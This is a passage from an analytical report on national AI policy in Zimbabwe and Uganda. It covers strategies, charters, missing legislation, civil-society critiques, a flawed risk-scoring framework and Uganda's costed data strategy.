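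Her ministry also has the 1.5 Million Coders programme to teach coding online, with support from the United Arab Emirates. The target is about one in ten Zimbabweans. Enrolments will probably far exceed completed courses, as they usually do in free online training, so the number of people who finish is the more useful figure.

She made her most specific promises at a breakfast meeting in Harare about three months after the launch. Chuma reports in *National AI Charter set for rollout as Government accelerates digital transformation* that she called implementation the "true measure" of the strategy and said the ministry had finalised a National AI Charter, a statement of ethical principles. Colleagues had assured her that the charter would be out within two weeks. She expected the government to appoint the regulatory committee "in the near future". The government had also launched the Grand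 Challenge by then, the first of the five flagships with a confirmed start. Chuma mentions no progress on the sandbox, the data platform or the fund.

The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe Cabinet Approves National Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2026) reported the cabinet's approval of the charter on 17 November, more than four months after the date Mavetera had given. The ministry had called the document finished too early, as had happened in Zambia in 2024.

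Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Zimbabwe Orders Every Ministry to Appoint AI Officer*, that every ministry and agency must name an AI liaison officer and write an implementation plan. This could help Mavetera, who can't give other ministers orders, because her staff will at least know whom to contact in each ministry. How much it helps will depend largely on whether the officers get time for the work or just add the title to an existing job.

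Someone will also have to read and compare the plans. The strategy assigns this kind of work to the implementation office, but it is unclear whether the office has a head or its own staff. The ICT ministry's regular officials may be doing its job for now.

### "Strategy without statute"

Magaya's main objection is that Zimbabwe has done "the easier half" by publishing a strategy but has not yet passed the laws that would make it enforceable. No act of parliament backs the proposed regulator, and someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm can still rely only on the Cyber and Data Protection Act. Magaya believes that many organisations already fall under the act's clauses on automated decisions without knowing it, and that there has been little visible enforcement.

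Magaya proposes an AI bill within twelve to eighteen months and a study of what the existing act covers and what a new one would need to add. Magaya argues that the bill should include a right to know when a machine has made a decision and a right to a meaningful explanation. Magaya would derive these rights from Ubuntu, since the strategy invokes it without specifying what it would require for someone refused a loan.

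Magaya also wants the government to publish the strategy's references. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were to articles that did not exist. Nobody has accused Zimbabwe of citing nonexistent articles, but a reference list would be an easy way to rule it out.

Some of the argument needs qualifying. The government can train teachers, award scholarships and build a data centre without an AI act, so the missing statute mainly affects the governance pillar. POTRAZ can also act today against AI systems that misuse personal data. A new law would matter most where the harm doesn't depend on personal data, for instance when a faulty model gives farmers the wrong planting dates. (Magaya also founded an AI compliance firm in Harare, as African Law Matters' *Strategy Without Statute* discloses, and such firms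 do well out of new regulation.)

At the launch, Mnangagwa called for a robust legal and ethical framework for AI, and his plans included putting the data protection act into operation, four years after it came into force. He did not promise a bill by any date. At the same event, the UN's Edward Kallon asked more specifically for impact assessments of high-risk systems, accessible ways to seek redress, and independent oversight.

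The November charter is the government's fullest answer so far. It includes oversight mechanisms and a complaints process, and the information minister, Zhemu Soda, said it introduces "binding commitments", according to Telecompaper's *Zimbabwean cabinet approves charter to establish ethical rules for AI*. The cabinet can hold its own ministries to these commitments, but not a bank or a private clinic, so the charter only partly closes the gap that Magaya describes.

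The government may still introduce an AI bill, but MISA Zimbabwe's review of digital legislation on 1 July 2026, which covered data protection, broadcasting and telecoms, included none. It is uncertain whether ministers have started drafting one since then. Under Magaya's timetable, which began around the end of May, they have until the second half of 2027. The European Union took about four and a half years to go from its first white paper to an AI act in force.

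### Central power and unequal access

MISA Zimbabwe instead complains that the strategy gives the executive too much power. It accepts that central coordination can speed up decisions, but objects that the people who run AI projects would also check them, since the president is at the top, a minister's staff act as secretariat, and regulation and delivery are in the same chain of command. Independent experts could join the working groups but would have no vote on policy, rules or money.

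MISA Zimbabwe is most worried about two of the strategy's proposals, which it describes in *Implications of Zimbabwe’s National AI Strategy on Freedom of Expression* (2026). A National Reality Check Platform would use AI to verify claims in the media and in government communications, and an AI–Cybersecurity Fusion Centre would monitor networks for threats in real time. The strategy does not specify who would run the platform or what criteria it would use to judge claims. Zimbabwe already criminalises "false data messages", and the authorities have used the offence against journalists. An official system that labelled a news story false could make such prosecutions easier.

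The same analysis complicates Mavetera's case for data sovereignty. Storing records in Zimbabwe keeps them away from foreign governments and companies, but Project Pangolin would also gather scattered databases in one place, where Zimbabwe's own security services could search them more easily. A 2025 telecoms bill adds to the concern because it would let the ICT minister appoint the board of the regulator, POTRAZ, after consulting the president, and issue binding directions to it in the "national interest". Mnangagwa's assurance that AI must be transparent, fair and free from bias doesn't address who could enforce this against the state.

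In July 2026 the group warned about inequality in *Zimbabwe AI dreams risk deepening inequality*, published in The Standard. It had already given reasons for concern in its June analysis. Fast connections, affordable data, devices and digital skills are much more common in cities than in the countryside, so a platform that opens up government data will mostly help people who are already well connected. Shona and Ndebele also have few established terms for AI, so a literacy campaign that relies on English words will lose part of its audience.

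The government has answers to this, though it did not offer them in reply to MISA Zimbabwe. The cabinet's statement of October 2025 promised to use AI to bridge the divide between urban and rural areas. *Zimbabwe eyes AI-driven public services* (Sibanda, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the social welfare minister, Edgar Moyo, told a UN summit in Baku that AI could cut delays and get help to vulnerable communities on time. Moyo cited a 2025 survey in which citizens complained of slow services but also of unequal access to digital platforms, and faster approval of welfare claims won't help families who can't submit them.

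The Universal Service Fund, which pays for telecoms in places that operators neglect, is meant to connect such families. The telecoms bill would widen the fund's purposes to include support for underserved communities and people with disabilities. It would also give 10% of the fund to Mavetera's ministry for government infrastructure and policy work, which could leave less for rural connections.

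## How far has Uganda's AI policy got?

Uganda had apparently still not approved an AI strategy in early December 2026, although officials had promised to launch one by the end of the year. It does have two assessments of its readiness for AI, a proposed method for scoring AI risks, and a costed data strategy.

Uganda's government began work on AI policy in 2018, when it set up a task force on AI and the "fourth industrial revolution", a label for the combined spread of AI, cloud computing, blockchain and other digital technologies. The task force's strategy, dated 2020, aimed to create 300,000 new earning opportunities by 2040, according to ITU's *Uganda national AI landscape assessment* (2025). The 2019 data protection act is still the main law that regulators can apply to AI. The ICT ministry began collecting ideas for a National Data Strategy in May 2023 but did not launch the strategy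 until October 2026.

### The 2025 landscape assessment

Baryomunsi's ministry and the ITU produced the assessment together. Washington Okori, an ITU expert, did the research in 2024. He reviewed laws and policies, surveyed organisations, consulted them through interviews and a webinar, and compared Uganda with Kenya, Rwanda and the United States.

The ministry chose 16 organisations that it knew were interested in AI. Thirteen were public bodies and three were companies, and none was a university. Twelve answered the questionnaire and 14 took part in the consultation. The telecoms regulator and the National Information Technology Authority (NITA-U) did not answer the questionnaire, so Okori relied on their websites and reports.

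| Survey finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Intend to introduce AI soon | 92% |
| Not aware of any national AI policy | 83% |
| Have no mechanism for dealing with algorithmic bias | 80% |
| Do not follow international AI standards | 67% |
| Not involved in any AI training | 64% |
| Think Uganda's capacity to produce AI-ready graduates is inadequate | 64% |
| Have no dedicated posts or units for AI skills | 60% |

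These percentages are imprecise because each of the 12 respondents accounts for about eight percentage points, and some questions had fewer answers. ITU calls the responses representative, but a ministry that picks organisations for their interest in AI will probably get more favourable answers than a random sample would give. Half the respondents also said the national AI policy had a positive effect on innovation, although no such policy existed at the time. They were presumably thinking of a future one.

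Ordinary servers made up 52% of the hardware that survey respondents reported, while graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training, made up 14%. Most of the specialised equipment seems to belong to private companies. Uganda's National Data Centre can host ordinary government systems, but Okori thought it probably lacked the chips, storage and network capacity for serious AI work. The government had laid 4,387 km of fibre connecting 1,480 public offices, but 4G covered only 31% of the country at the end of 2023.

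Even so, respondents saw skills as the bigger problem. Lack of skills accounted for 48% of the answers about barriers to AI, while infrastructure and funding accounted for 19% each. Public awareness and training are likewise high priorities in the recommendations, while data systems and infrastructure are medium ones. Okori also recommended a national AI policy, a public computing centre that start-ups and researchers could afford, and regulatory sandboxes. Another proposal is for every public body to identify people by the same number, such as their national ID number. This would make it much easier to link records, whether for good or harmful purposes.

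In his foreword, Baryomunsi wrote that AI could help Uganda "leapfrog development" by raising farm productivity, developing people's skills and widening economic opportunity. He asked government agencies, companies and donors to carry out the recommendations. He did not commit his own ministry to a date or a budget for any of them.

### A score for AI risks

The assessment also proposes a risk management framework for ministries and the companies they oversee. It borrows heavily from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework and adds elements of the European Union's AI Act and international technical standards.

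A ministry would first write down what an AI system is for and whom it could harm. It would then rate the likelihood and severity of each risk from 1 to 5 and combine the two ratings, apparently by multiplying them. A score of 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 9 is moderate, 9 to 16 is high, and 17 to 25 is unacceptable. Depending on the result, officials could accept the risk, reduce it, transfer it to an insurer or supplier, or drop the system.

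Suppose a hospital wants software that decides which patients a doctor sees first, and a mistake could kill several people, which is a severity of 5. If officials judge such a mistake "possible", which is a 3, the score is 15. The risk is high and needs immediate attention, but the hospital doesn't have to abandon the software. The score is unacceptable only if officials think deaths are likely.

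But the framework's written definition of an unacceptable risk contradicts its arithmetic, because it also covers any risk with a catastrophic impact, however improbable. Two smaller errors are that a score of 9 is both moderate and high, and that "limited" harm can mean harm to "less than 1 person". The basic method is common and workable, but the details need correcting before a ministry uses it to decide whether a system is safe enough.

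Each ministry's accounting officer, the official answerable for its spending, would appoint an AI officer to coordinate the work. Reports would go at least twice a year to an AI National Task Force, the highest body in the scheme.

### Baryomunsi's policy and the missing task force

Baryomunsi announced a task force on 5 June 2025, at a data protection conference. According to Kaweesa (2025), in *Uganda to Have AI Regulation Policy in 6 Months*, he said the government had begun drafting an AI policy and that he would name the task force "in the coming days". The six-month deadline appears only in the headline, so it would be unfair to hold him to it.

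Most of the speech concerned privacy, which he called a fundamental right. He wanted Uganda to adopt AI quickly without suffering its "side effects", and said technology must work "for humanity and not against it". He gave no detail of what the policy would require or forbid.

It is unclear whether he ever appointed the task force. Nine months later, the digital rights group Unwanted Witness was still asking the ministry to create a "National AI Taskforce or Council". In its accounts of its consultations, the ministry credits officials, partner organisations and a consultant, but no task force. It seems more likely that the ministry went ahead without one, though he may have named members who did little in public.

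### Why the policy became a strategy for emerging technologies

Uganda's cabinet had told the Ministry of ICT and National Guidance to write an AI policy, but the ministry decided on a broader strategy. Ambrose Ruyooka, the ministry's commissioner for research and development, explained why at a consultation described in its *Ministry Engages Stakeholders on Uganda’s National Emerging Technologies Strategy*. He said that while drafting the policy, officials realised that AI "does not exist in isolation". The strategy would have AI as its "flagship technology" and also cover blockchain, cloud computing, big data and quantum computing.

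A crop-disease model needs data to learn from and computers to run on, so AI rules that ignored data and cloud services would leave out much of what AI depends on. Ruyooka also wanted the strategy to serve the main sectors of the Fourth National Development Plan, including farming, tourism, mining and manufacturing. These sectors will rarely buy AI on its own.

The case for including blockchain and quantum computing is weaker. Few Ugandan ministries will need rules for quantum computers this decade, and every added subject means more experts to consult and more text for the cabinet to approve. Uganda had also already tried a broad strategy in 2020, covering AI, cloud computing, blockchain and big data, and five years later the cabinet evidently still thought AI needed its own policy. In its account, the ministry doesn't explain how the new strategy would relate to the 2020 one.

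Timothy Waema, a professor at the University of Nairobi in Kenya, is the consultant supporting the work, which involves expert interviews and focus groups in different sectors. The Ministry of ICT and National Guidance says the findings will shape the final design. It also plans to follow guidance from UNESCO and the OECD.

AI has since returned to the title. By May 2026 the ministry was calling the document the National AI and Emerging Technologies Strategy, and by October officials were referring simply to a national AI strategy. These names probably all refer to the same document. It is for the cabinet to decide whether a strategy would satisfy its request for a policy.

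### Unwanted Witness asks for safeguards first

In March 2026 Unwanted Witness sent the ministry its views on the draft strategy. The organisation argues in *On the Development of Uganda’s National Emerging Technologies Strategy* (2026) that the government should put safeguards in place before promoting AI widely, because public bodies and companies already use personal data heavily with too little supervision.

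Its main example is the 2026 general election. The group says the authorities processed voters' data on a large scale while compliance with data protection safeguards was low. It fears AI would make it easier to profile voters, target them with political messages and spread deepfakes. It also complains that the ICT ministry, NITA-U, the telecoms regulator and the data protection office have overlapping duties, so each can leave a problem to the others.

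The group proposes to regulate in stages:

- **Now:** the ministry issues interim guidelines for public bodies and companies that already use AI.
- **Next:** regulators write rules for elections, digital lending, digital identity and surveillance, where the group thinks the risks are greatest.
- **Later:** parliament passes a general AI law that sets out people's rights, developers' duties and who is liable for harm.

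It also wants compulsory impact assessments, covering both privacy and human rights, and close checks on high-risk systems before anyone uses them.

The group offers too little evidence about the election to support its argument. It mostly cites its own January 2026 statement for its claims about voter data. Several of its examples, such as fingerprint checks and identity databases, also raise privacy problems that aren't specific to AI. But this partly supports its view that the state should enforce the existing data protection act first. The staged plan is also sensible because its first stage needs no new law.

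It is unclear whether the ministry replied. NITA-U has since expressed a similar view on timing, though not in response to the group. Its director of e-government services, Julian Rweju, said that regulation "usually comes late" and that NITA-U was encouraging each sector to write its own rules without waiting for a national policy. Nalubwama (2026) reports in *Govt to launch National AI Strategy this year* that the Bank of Uganda has already issued rules on AI in finance.

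Rweju also described the kind of system that worries Unwanted Witness. NITA-U uses AI to look for patterns in how people use government websites, and it can link this activity to their national IDs. Someone who often searches for farming information would see more services for farmers. "Using the National ID, there is a lot we pick up," she said. That purpose is harmless, but the same records could show who had looked up a medical condition or a legal complaint. The data protection act limits the reuse of personal data for new purposes, so the data protection office has good reason to examine this system now. However, that office is part of NITA-U, so it would be judging its parent body's project.

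At the same event, Christopher Kantinti, an official at the national identity authority, said people should be able to have an AI system's decision corrected, and that AI should not be left to decide matters that affect an individual.

### UNESCO's readiness report

Uganda finished most of its UNESCO readiness assessment just before Baryomunsi left the ministry. Officials, academics, companies and civil society groups met in Kampala on 26 May 2026 to validate the report. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, who heads the AI lab at Makerere University, led the research.

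Uganda's AI readiness report found that the country has active research institutions, innovation hubs and government programmes in AI. It also found gaps in areas including AI-specific regulation, digital infrastructure, AI literacy and data governance, according to the Ministry of ICT and National Guidance's *Government of Uganda and UNESCO Validate Uganda’s AI Readiness Report* (2026).

Okori had found much the same gaps two years earlier. The agreement is some evidence that the gaps are real, because the later study was led by an academic and drew on wider consultation, although the ministry was a partner in both. It also suggests that Uganda doesn't need a third study to identify them. The ministry says the recommendations will be used in the strategy, but it had already been consulting on the strategy for months by then, so Waema and the officials may have had to fit them into a well-advanced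 draft.

### Lumumba, Odria and the wait for a launch

Lumumba became minister two weeks after the workshop. One of her junior ministers, Alioni Yorke Odria, gave the first prominent speech on AI under her leadership, at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva on 6 July, on behalf of President Museveni. He said Uganda had not come to receive rules that others had written: "We come to help write them." The Ministry of ICT and National Guidance's *Uganda Calls for AI Governance to Be Shaped with Developing Countries* (2026) records that he asked for help with computing power, skills and finance, and for technical standards that would let other countries recognise and trust systems built in Uganda.

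Odria said Africa has less than 1% of the world's computing capacity for AI. Ugandan developers can rent computers abroad, but they pay in foreign currency and depend on foreign suppliers. Odria did not mention the AI strategy. Uganda would have a stronger claim to help write the world's AI rules if it could point to AI rules of its own.

He also gave AI a direct role in the government's plan to expand the economy tenfold, from $50 billion to $500 billion, by 2040. That would require growth of about 18% a year in dollar terms for 14 years, and a ministry official put current growth at 6.3%. Odria did not estimate how much of the difference AI could make up.

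Lumumba's own statements have been about practical uses. In November she visited a pilot "smart village" in Butaleja, eastern Uganda, and said digital services must reach rural people. allAfrica's *Lumumba Calls for Digital Transformation As Govt Assesses Smart Village Project* (2026) contains no remark by her about AI.

She was more specific on 4 December, when she spoke to more than 700 graduates of a state ICT college. Many small farmers struggle to find the right fertilisers, pesticides and acaricides (chemicals that kill ticks), and she asked the graduates to build AI tools that would explain the choices in local languages. This is a good use of AI if the translations are reliable. But a wrong dose of acaricide can kill a cow, so somebody would have to test the tools with farmers and vets.

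She also wants Ugandans to replace imported software because payments to foreign suppliers leave the country, according to *Lumumba challenges ICT graduates to develop local technologies* (Masaba, 2026). She said the government was ready to buy local work, which could help new firms if ministries do place orders. Some of the money would still go abroad, though, since a Ugandan app may well run on a foreign company's model and servers.

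The clearest policy step since June has been the National Data Strategy, which Joyce Ssebugwawo, Lumumba's other junior minister, launched on 20 October. It covers the five financial years to 2030/31 and has three pillars: data governance, data infrastructure and data use. The UN Development Programme and UN Global Pulse, the UN secretary-general's innovation lab, gave technical support, according to allAfrica's *Why ICT Ministry Launched Uganda's National Data Strategy 2026-2031* (2026).

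The plan would cost 1.6 trillion shillings, or more than $400 million. *Uganda launches National Data Strategy* (Masaba, 2026) reports that the government expects to provide 1.2 trillion and raise about 334 billion by selling data services. Anonymous crop statistics would be fairly safe to sell, but a ministry that depends on sales for a fifth of the funding may feel some pressure to offer detailed records about individuals, which would not be safe.

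The strategy's reported target of raising national data storage to 10 terabytes looks like a mistake, because that much data fits on a single hard drive. The true figure may be 10 petabytes, a thousand times as much. The other targets are more plausible and include two data centres built to the highest reliability standard, a national data policy and a data law. The finance ministry is to chair the steering committee, which should help with funding.

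At the launch, the permanent secretary, Amina Zawedde, said AI was "only as intelligent and ethical as the data that feeds it". She has defended starting with data as a deliberate choice. According to the UN Development Programme, only 36% of the indicators in the national development plan have any data, which supports her case. With so much data missing, the government will struggle to train or check an AI system on its records.

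She also confirmed that the AI strategy was still in preparation. Three weeks earlier, the government had planned to launch it before the end of the year, but Lumumba did not mention it to the graduates on 4 December. Ministers do not normally announce cabinet decisions at graduations, so her silence is only weak evidence that the strategy had not been approved, but there was no other sign of approval by then.

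The data strategy gives some idea of how long the remaining steps can take. The ministry stopped collecting ideas for it in August 2024 and launched it 26 months later, after preparing a costed plan. At that pace the AI strategy would appear in 2028. The ministry could meet its December deadline by postponing the costing, but Uganda would then, like Zimbabwe, have a long list of plans and no budget for them.
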